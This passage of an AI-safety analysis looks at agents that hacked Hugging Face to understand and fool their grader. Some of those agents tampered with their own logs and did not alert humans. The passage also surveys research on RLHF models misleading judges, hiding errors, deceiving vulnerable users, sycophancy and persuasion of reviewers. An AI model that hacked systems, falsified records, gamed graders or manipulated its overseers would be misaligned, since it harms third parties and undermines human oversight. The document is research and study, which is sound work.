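The grader checked only the flag, so some of the tasks that models had previously "solved" may also have been impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If the same share applies to the tasks, about 270 to 360 of them are impossible, but only 198 had never received a correct answer. Unless the estimate is too high, models must have obtained the flag in some other way on at least 70 tasks.

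### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, and adds that their reasoning about the grader kept many of them going after they had the flag. Wijk and colleagues put the grader first. They had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour, on July 11. An agent could have several reasons:

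| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target software reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified about 60% of agents as trying to understand the grader and about 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a record of another agent's attempt might reveal both a solution and how the grader treated it.

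METR and Redwood Research say that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The order of events supports this account of the attack itself. By July 11, the agents had been able to produce any flag for more than a day, so they had no use for a list of answers. A worked solution that used the intended flaw would still have helped, but many agents were confident that their task had none. OpenAI's account better fits the earlier stage, when agents were searching the internet for material about their tasks and came across Hugging Face.

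The agent's motive affects which remedies would work. Keeping solutions off the internet would hinder an agent that is looking for answers, but not one that already has the answer and is trying to make it look honestly earned. OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. Its later page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, with updates through September, attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which is broad enough to cover both motives.

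### Agents rarely stopped or asked a human

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. A few refused, including one that saw what the others were doing to Hugging Face and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't."

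Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so. Some thought reporting the problem wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. One agent that came across evidence of the breach wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it had the authority to deal with them.

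The test gave the agents no obvious person to ask, so their silence is weaker evidence about their disposition than if they had ignored a clear way to report. An option to stop and ask for human help might have reduced the cheating. In ImpossibleBench, such an option reduced cheating by two OpenAI models but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model and plans to reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

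### Tampering aimed at a program

At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% succeeded in altering part of it, in what appeared to be small tests. Whenever agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated grader. OpenAI also found little evidence that they were trying to get past human reviewers.

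OpenAI reported that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. However, Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Those were easy to spot, but the investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler changes. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack.

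The agents expected a program to judge their work, so they had little reason to deceive a person about it, and the lack of such attempts doesn't show that they would have been unwilling. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents for permission. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. But some agents were willing to mislead people in smaller ways, such as attaching harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files that Hugging Face staff might see.

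The incident is strong evidence that agents will put great effort into fooling an automated grader when they can't do the task. It doesn't show how much effort they would need to convince a human that they had done it.

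## How often human graders approve wrong work

How hard it is to convince a person depends partly on how often people approve wrong work when nobody is trying to fool them. Like a medical test, a human overseer can make two kinds of error: rejecting right work and accepting wrong work. Let *t* be the share of right work that the overseer approves and *f* the false positive rate. An honest attempt that turns out right with probability *q* then wins approval with probability

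*p*ₜ = *q*·*t* + (1 − *q*)·*f*

Wrong work that looks equally good wins approval with probability *p*ₘ = *f*. The honest attempt is therefore ahead by only *q*(*t* − *f*).

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's result is right. The programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. If approval is worth 100 points, an agent that is always right would average only 23 points more from these judges than an agent that is always wrong. On a hard task, where honest work is right 20% of the time, an honest agent would lead by less than 5 points, and a little extra effort on its part would cancel that lead. If the judges approved only 5% of wrong work, the honest agent's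 lead on the same task would be about 14 points, and wrong work would average 5 points instead of 51.

The false positive rate also depends on the work being judged, so training can raise it even if the judges stay just as careful. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are sloppy and half are fluent, and the judges approve 20% of the sloppy ones and 70% of the fluent ones. Their false positive rate is 45%. RL makes the fluent mistakes more common because they get more reward, and the rate climbs towards 70%. A rate measured before training can therefore underestimate the rate after training.

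### Judges before and after RLHF

In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured this effect with human judges. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on test cases they wrote. Each task used 250 questions.

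The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One came from a reward model fitted to human judgements of arguments in the same task, and the other from a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. Judges in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different judges' verdicts.

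| Task and reward | Judges' overall error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF | Rise in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper's summary reports as percentages. In relative terms, both increases were about 60%. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more often than chance. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points across the three experiments, while the models' true accuracy barely changed.

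The judges worked at least as hard after RLHF as before, but the model's output had changed. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both times. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In its reading answers, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The judges could easily find the error in the first program, but the second passed every test they wrote.

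When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for true correctness, accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than RL itself, made the models more misleading.

### A flaw in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model was rarely given enough of the story to answer the question. The code cut the stories to less than a tenth of their average length. Using GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward models scored only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

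The model therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one. In the formula, *t* and *f* were about equal, so a correct answer added almost nothing to the reward, and the model could increase it only by sounding more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. This is the expected result if training favors whichever is easier, doing the task or manipulating the grader, since the model could now earn more reward by reading the story and answering correctly.

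When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as it had in their rerun of the original setup, so their other changes also mattered. They did not retest the task-specific reward. They also did not repeat the human study, so they could not tell whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes were more convincing than before.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many developers shorten long texts during training, and that real judges often have no time to check an answer against a long source. The second point is a fair reason to study reward models with limited information, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model answering the question, which a developer who wanted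 correct answers would try to avoid.

The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. But the programming model trained on two simple tests, so the result is only indirect evidence about training on human verdicts.

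The 2024 figures therefore show how easily a model can mislead people after training on a weak reward. They are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people today, especially since both models were small and are now old. More recent work does find that RLHF can encourage misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a model trained with RLHF received the top rating for more than 80% of its responses, well above the share before training. On questions about politics, its use of weasel words rose by 9.8% and its use of true but misleading statements rose by 4.1%. But that study measured satisfaction and style, not how often judges accepted wrong answers.

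### When the overseer sees only part of the work

Even a careful judge can approve bad work if the evidence is incomplete. In a theorem by Lang and colleagues, RLHF then favours an agent that makes the human overestimate its work (deceptive inflation) or gives up real value to correct an underestimate (overjustification).

In their example, an assistant that installs software can earn more reward by hiding an error. The installation works half the time, and the human judges the result from a log file. Hiding an error makes a failed installation harder to repair.

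| What happened | True value | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Installation works | 10 | Success |
| Installation fails, error visible | −5 | Error |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −8 | Nothing |
| Agent doesn't try | 0 | Nothing |

If the agent leaves errors visible, its average value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5, and the human estimates this correctly. If it hides them, the true average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1.

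Now suppose the human thinks there is a 25% chance that an empty log conceals a failure and a 75% chance that the agent didn't try. An empty log then appears to be worth 0.25 × (−8) = −2, so hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. RLHF reinforces hiding errors because 4 is more than 2.5, even though hiding them lowers the true value from 2.5 to 1. The average overestimate rises from 0 to 3, so this is deceptive inflation.

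The 25% estimate may have been accurate before training, when the agent often skipped the installation. Once the agent has learned to install the software and hide errors, every empty log means the installation failed. The human would have to raise the estimate above 62.5% before showing errors earned the agent a higher reward than hiding them.

But a more suspicious human can cause the opposite problem. Suppose another installation always works and is worth 10, but leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging. The detailed log proves that the installation worked, but it is tedious to read, which reduces the value to 8. If the human sees an empty log and thinks there is a 60% chance that the installation worked and a 40% chance that the agent did nothing, they rate the result at 6. The agent therefore gets a higher rating by turning on detailed logging, and the human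 loses 2 points of real value. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues tested whether the training system could correct for what the human can't see. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy, they gave the system an exact description of what the human believed on seeing each log. The system then found the best policy in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the system couldn't learn from the human's choices that the human disliked the suppression. Real developers would also have to work out what each judge believes, which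 may be harder than showing the judges more of the work.

### Models that single out vulnerable users

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose 2% of users would approve a harmful answer 90% of the time, while everyone else would approve it 5% of the time. A model that gave everyone the harmful answer would get approval only 6.7% of the time. If it can recognise the vulnerable users, it can give the harmful answer only to them and get approval 90% of the time.

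In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on positive and negative ratings from other language models playing the part of users. In one setting, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist about urges such as drug use or theft. Even when only 2% of the users would reward encouragement to act on these urges, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. The vulnerable users' background details suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still targeted them when the researchers left out any statement that they were gullible.

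In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned an error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to recognise.

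Adding ordinary safety training didn't help much either, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on safety benchmarks, which could have led a developer to underestimate the problem. The harmful behaviour also appeared in larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. The results show that a model can learn during training to identify a small vulnerable group, but they don't show how many real users belong to one. Paid judges are harder to target than users because the model usually doesn't know who will read its answer and can only learn what works on judges in general. With a user, the conversation contains clues about that person.

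### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on feedback from users. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

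The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. In its post, the company describes this as an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the other changes. The company first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

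OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well on the standard tests, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The rollout finished on April 25. The problem was clear by April 27, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

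The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward. People who give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial, so a second round of approval adds little evidence that the first was right. The expert testers were looking for something different, and their doubts proved more useful. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and block a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

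The incident is good evidence that a company can reward a model for behaviour that users approve of but that is bad for them, and then release that model. It doesn't provide a false positive rate, because OpenAI did not publish how often users approved bad answers.

### Do time, pay, expertise and tools help?

The judges in the 2024 study worked under tight deadlines, and more time would probably have helped them. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so people can evidently answer them. But judges don't always use extra time where they need it. The programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They were about equally confident either way, at around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, so those who missed the error had little reason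 to keep looking.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied widely. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people judging AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can increase without improving the answer.

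Better pay doesn't guarantee careful judgement. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programming task, they paid $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on human judgements, screened the participants and offered a bonus for passing an attention check, but only 24% passed. Neither study compared different levels of pay, so higher pay may still help somewhat.

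Experts sometimes judge more accurately, but they still make many errors. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, programming experience and Python skill did not predict who judged accurately. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, this fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The radiologists were making their own diagnoses, so these figures measure deference to AI rather than how often graders approve finished work that is wrong.

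Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) had a task closer to grading. They checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts objected to 10% of the correct ratings and 44% of the wrong ones, so their false positive rate, the share of wrong ratings they did not object to, was 56%. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to check independently.

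Tools that make work easier to inspect have had mixed results. Wen and colleagues' judges could run the programs, but the trained model's wrong programs often passed the tests they chose. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, written explanations gave programmers no overall benefit, and explanations that left out part of what an assertion did made them more confident than no explanation did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. AI reviewers may be more useful, since those tested in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had a false positive rate of about 1%. However, a model trained against them might learn to raise that rate.

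Judges can do much better when they have expertise, time and a demanding procedure. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 mathematicians to assess 39 AI-written solutions to research problems. Two or three specialists reviewed each solution without knowing which system had produced it. They noticed that the proofs tended to gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. The proofs also tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail, which a hurried judge might have taken as a sign of quality.

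Even this process has no known false positive rate, because the referees' verdicts were the standard of correctness. Experts can also disagree. When several mathematicians graded the same AI proofs for *IMProofBench* (2025), their scores on a scale from 0 to 3 matched exactly in 56.2% of comparisons, though some of them were less expert in the topic than the benchmark's usual graders.

Careful review is also hard to provide at the scale RLHF needs. With two or three referees per solution, the mathematicians had to write between 78 and 117 reports. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 human judgements to train just one of their reward models.

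## What persuasion tests show about the cost of changing minds

No one tried to persuade the programmers who approved half of the wrong assertions. An agent that also argues for its work should win approval more often, and persuasion research gives some idea of how much more often. Researchers compare people's opinions after a conversation with those of a control group, or count how often a persuader wins a staged game or how often a model attempts persuasion when asked. Opinion change and game results help estimate *p*ₘ, the chance that influence succeeds, and message length roughly indicates the effort, *c*ₘ. How often a model attempts persuasion is part of its disposition.

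### Opinions before and after a conversation

The largest study so far is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The model's instructions were to win them over to a particular side. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The measure of persuasion was

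effect = (average final opinion after a persuasive chat) − (average final opinion in the control group)

The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. Conversations worked 41% to 52% better than a single 200-word message written by the same model.

Making a model more persuasive took little effort. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as possible, raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the researchers generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched an older version of the much larger GPT-4o. By comparison, training a model with ten times as much computing added about 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual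 added less than half a point. The method used on Llama resembles RLHF, which also relies on a program that predicts how people will react, so training for approval might teach a model some of the same skill.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professional human fact-checkers, rated 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the prompt asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points. In those settings, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (about 6.6 claims) were inaccurate. On average,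 models made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16% (about 0.9 claims) were inaccurate.

The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People seem to respond to the number of claims they hear without being able to tell which are true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

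If listeners don't check an agent's claims, the agent gains nothing by checking them itself, and checking takes effort. A reviewer who looks up even a few claims gives the agent a reason to be accurate.

### Beating experts by writing more

The 2026 study, by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared models with people who had a record of changing minds. These are the results for opinions on UK policy, in points on the same kind of scale:

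| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them then trained against the AI that had beaten them but still trailed it by 4.1 points.

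The models' advantage came from how much they could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

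An agent that submits work with a written defence has the same advantage, because extra words take it almost no effort. A model wrote about 6.5 replies per conversation at 294 words each, or some 1,900 words in total, which is probably less than it would write while reasoning through one hard programming problem. Of the people who began by opposing the model's side, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human persuaders. The model therefore wrote roughly 4,000 words per convert, or more if some of them would have changed sides anyway.

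When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline limits what a single conversation can do in politics, but it does little to protect an overseer, because the persuasion only has to last until the overseer records a verdict.

The models also changed how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence.

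### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so a 12-point shift doesn't show whether anyone accepted something false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions with two possible answers. Of 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

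| Answer the persuader argued for | Quiz takers who chose it, with Claude | Quiz takers who chose it, with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

This experiment is closer to the situation of an agent seeking approval. The quiz taker acts as a judge with a reason to find the truth, and the researchers know the right answers. The same persuader argues for both right and wrong answers, so the results give *t* and *f*, the approval rates for right and wrong work.

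If approval is worth 100 points, human persuaders would have earned an average of 50 points more for arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, and Claude would have earned 43 more. Claude's greater skill therefore helped wrong answers more than right ones, perhaps partly because right answers had less room to improve. On a hard task where honest work is right only 20% of the time, its advantage over arguing for a wrong answer would shrink from Claude's 43 points to less than 9, assuming an honest agent defends its mistakes as convincingly as Claude defended wrong answers.

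Much of the approval that wrong answers received did not come from persuasion. People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so they chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. Arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when Claude made them and by 7.8 when humans did. Arguments for right answers raised it by 12.2 points when Claude made them and by 7.8 when humans did.

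Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because quiz takers became less willing to accept its wrong answers. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their agreement with Claude averaged 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the people who resisted Claude and those who didn't, but no such gap appeared with human persuaders.

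In the cost model, an agent that loses a judge's trust is penalized on later tasks. This penalty works only if the judge meets the same agent repeatedly and learns when its own judgments were wrong. A developer who spreads a model's answers among many judges, without telling them which model wrote each one, removes most of the penalty.

The two research teams disagree about why models persuade. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's use of words such as "completely" and "totally" explained part of its advantage over the humans. Claude also wrote about five times as many words per question, but length didn't reliably explain its advantage once they accounted for other features of its language. In the 2026 policy debates, the models used fewer such words than the humans, and the number of factual claims explained most of their lead. The settings may account for the difference, since confidence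 could matter more when someone is choosing between two answers to a trivia question.

DeepSeek v3 did less well in a follow-up. It clearly beat the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers, by 34.7% to 28.2% on the question types that both had faced.

### Manipulative tactics and willingness to try

Persuasion can change people's minds by giving them sound reasons or by bypassing their judgement, and opinion surveys count both kinds of change. To measure attempts at manipulation separately from their effects, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had a hidden aim. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations, while in others they gave it only the aim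 and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that also argued for one side.

In the policy discussions, the researchers counted eight kinds of tactic. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when the prompt asked for them and in 8.8% when it didn't. The two groups of participants did not differ significantly in their beliefs or actions, but both changed their beliefs more often than the people who read the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were the least useful and were associated with less change in belief.

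The model had the most effect on investment choices and the least on health, where explicitly instructing it to manipulate people did make them more likely to switch sides. But the policy results suggest that an agent can persuade people without threats or guilt, so a monitor that looks for obvious manipulation could miss a one-sided argument that works just as well.

Other tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, described in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, asks a model to convince a user of a statement and measures how often it tries. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on plainly harmful topics such as violent crime, but refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining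 human control. Gemini 3 Pro tried in almost every case, although its rate of attempts on plainly harmful topics fell from about 90% to about 25% when it reasoned for longer.

A refusal rate like this is weak evidence about what an agent would do to its own overseer. The prompt openly asks for persuasion, so a model can recognise the request and decline it. An agent seeking approval for its code receives no such request, and it may write persuasively simply because training rewarded that style.

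### How companies test for it

Company safety frameworks mostly treat persuasion as something a bad actor might use a model for. Google DeepMind (2025) added a danger level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies the level to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so contribute to severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory and lists it under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

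A model that talks its own reviewer into approving faulty work doesn't fit that category, because no outsider is misusing it. Google handles misalignment under a separate level, which covers a model's awareness of its situation and its ability to get around basic oversight. Persuading a reviewer could count as getting around oversight, but the definition doesn't mention persuasion, so both the manipulation tests and the oversight tests could miss this behavior.

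The test results are also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind (2026) uses experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues to check new models, including Gemini 3 Pro. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) said that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models did, but found no evidence that it was more successful. Kowal and colleagues reply that the odds of people switching sides had more than doubled on average compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the test had too few participants to establish a difference. They think the new model is probably more effective. The margins of error are so wide that the result is consistent with anything from no increase to a large one.

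Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents, where in one scenario the model tries to discourage people from voting. To measure ability, the testers use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reports that this version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for its second tier of harmful manipulation. But the test's targets are simulated, and scores appear to be too close to the top to tell strong models apart.

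### What a direct comparison would look like

None of these tests measures how hard it is to get faulty work past a trained reviewer. A reviewer can check work by running code or looking up a citation, but opinions about housing policy can't be checked that way. Knowledge does seem to help a little. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But the agent may need to do less persuading, since reviewers often approve wrong work anyway.

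The tests also leave out the assigned task. The researchers told Claude which quiz answer to argue for, so nobody could compare the effort of finding the correct answer with the effort of persuading someone that an answer was correct. The Wordle tests allowed both honest play and cheating, but cheating involved a file, and there was no one to persuade. Wen and colleagues used human judges and real tasks, but they compared a model before and after training and didn't record how much effort it would have taken to do the task or to persuade the judges.

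An experiment that fills this gap would use the same model, tasks and reviewers throughout. The tasks could be programming problems at several levels of difficulty, with hidden tests to settle whether each solution is right. The model would face every problem under three conditions:

- It has to solve the problem, and submits its program with a short standard description.
- It receives one of its own failed programs, can't repair it, and tries to get it approved by explaining and defending it.
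- It earns a reward for approval however it gets it, or a smaller fixed reward for reporting that it failed.

Reviewers would earn money for correct verdicts and wouldn't know which condition a program came from. They would also judge some failed programs with only the standard description, to show how much approval the arguments add. The researchers would record every word the model wrote, every tool it used and how long each reviewer took. They would repeat the test with different limits on the model's effort to measure how much approval it can gain with a given amount of work or persuasion.

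Suppose a model gains 100 points for approval and loses one for every 1,000 words it writes. Persuasion takes 2,000 words and succeeds half the time on any problem, so its expected score is 48. Honest work might succeed 90% of the time with 2,000 words on an easy problem, 70% with 15,000 on a medium one, and 40% with 40,000 on a hard one, giving expected scores of 88, 55 and 0. A model that maximizes its expected score will work honestly on the easy and medium problems and use persuasion on the hard one, unless reporting failure earns more than 48 points.

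The free-choice condition would show whether the model behaves this way. If it turns to persuasion on the medium problems, something other than these payoffs is leading it to cheat. If it keeps working honestly on the hard ones, its reluctance to cheat is worth at least 48 points, and the researchers could raise the reward for approval to see when it starts cheating. This would measure the model's disposition to cheat, which has been hard to separate from its ability in the experiments so far.

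The amount of reviewing would be manageable. Telling a 50% approval rate from a 60% one takes about 390 verdicts in each group, so comparing work and persuasion at three levels of difficulty takes about 2,300. At ten minutes a verdict, that is a little under 400 hours. The free-choice runs would add to this total. More verdicts would also be needed because those from one reviewer, or on one problem, tend to resemble each other.

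A model might refuse to defend a program it knows is wrong, or defend it half-heartedly, which would make persuasion look more difficult than it is. A helpful-only model would reduce this problem but might choose differently from the model people actually use. Researchers would also need to repeat the test after training the model on reviewers' approval, because practice could make persuasion easier, just as it makes programming easier. The design also depends on the hidden tests, so it only works for problems whose solutions someone already knows how to check.

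## What happens when tasks exceed human ability

Hidden tests can determine whether a program works only if someone knows enough to write them. AI agents now solve some problems that no person had solved, so overseers increasingly have to judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Whether an agent then gains more by influencing the overseer than by doing the task depends on how the agent's skill changes relative to the overseer's judgement.

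In a simple model, an agent that tries a task solves it with probability *s*. If it instead hands in a polished failure, meaning wrong work made to look right, the overseer catches it with probability *q*. Suppose the overseer approves all right work and both routes take the same effort. Influence then pays more whenever

1 − *q* > *s*

The left side is the false positive rate for wrong work at its most convincing.

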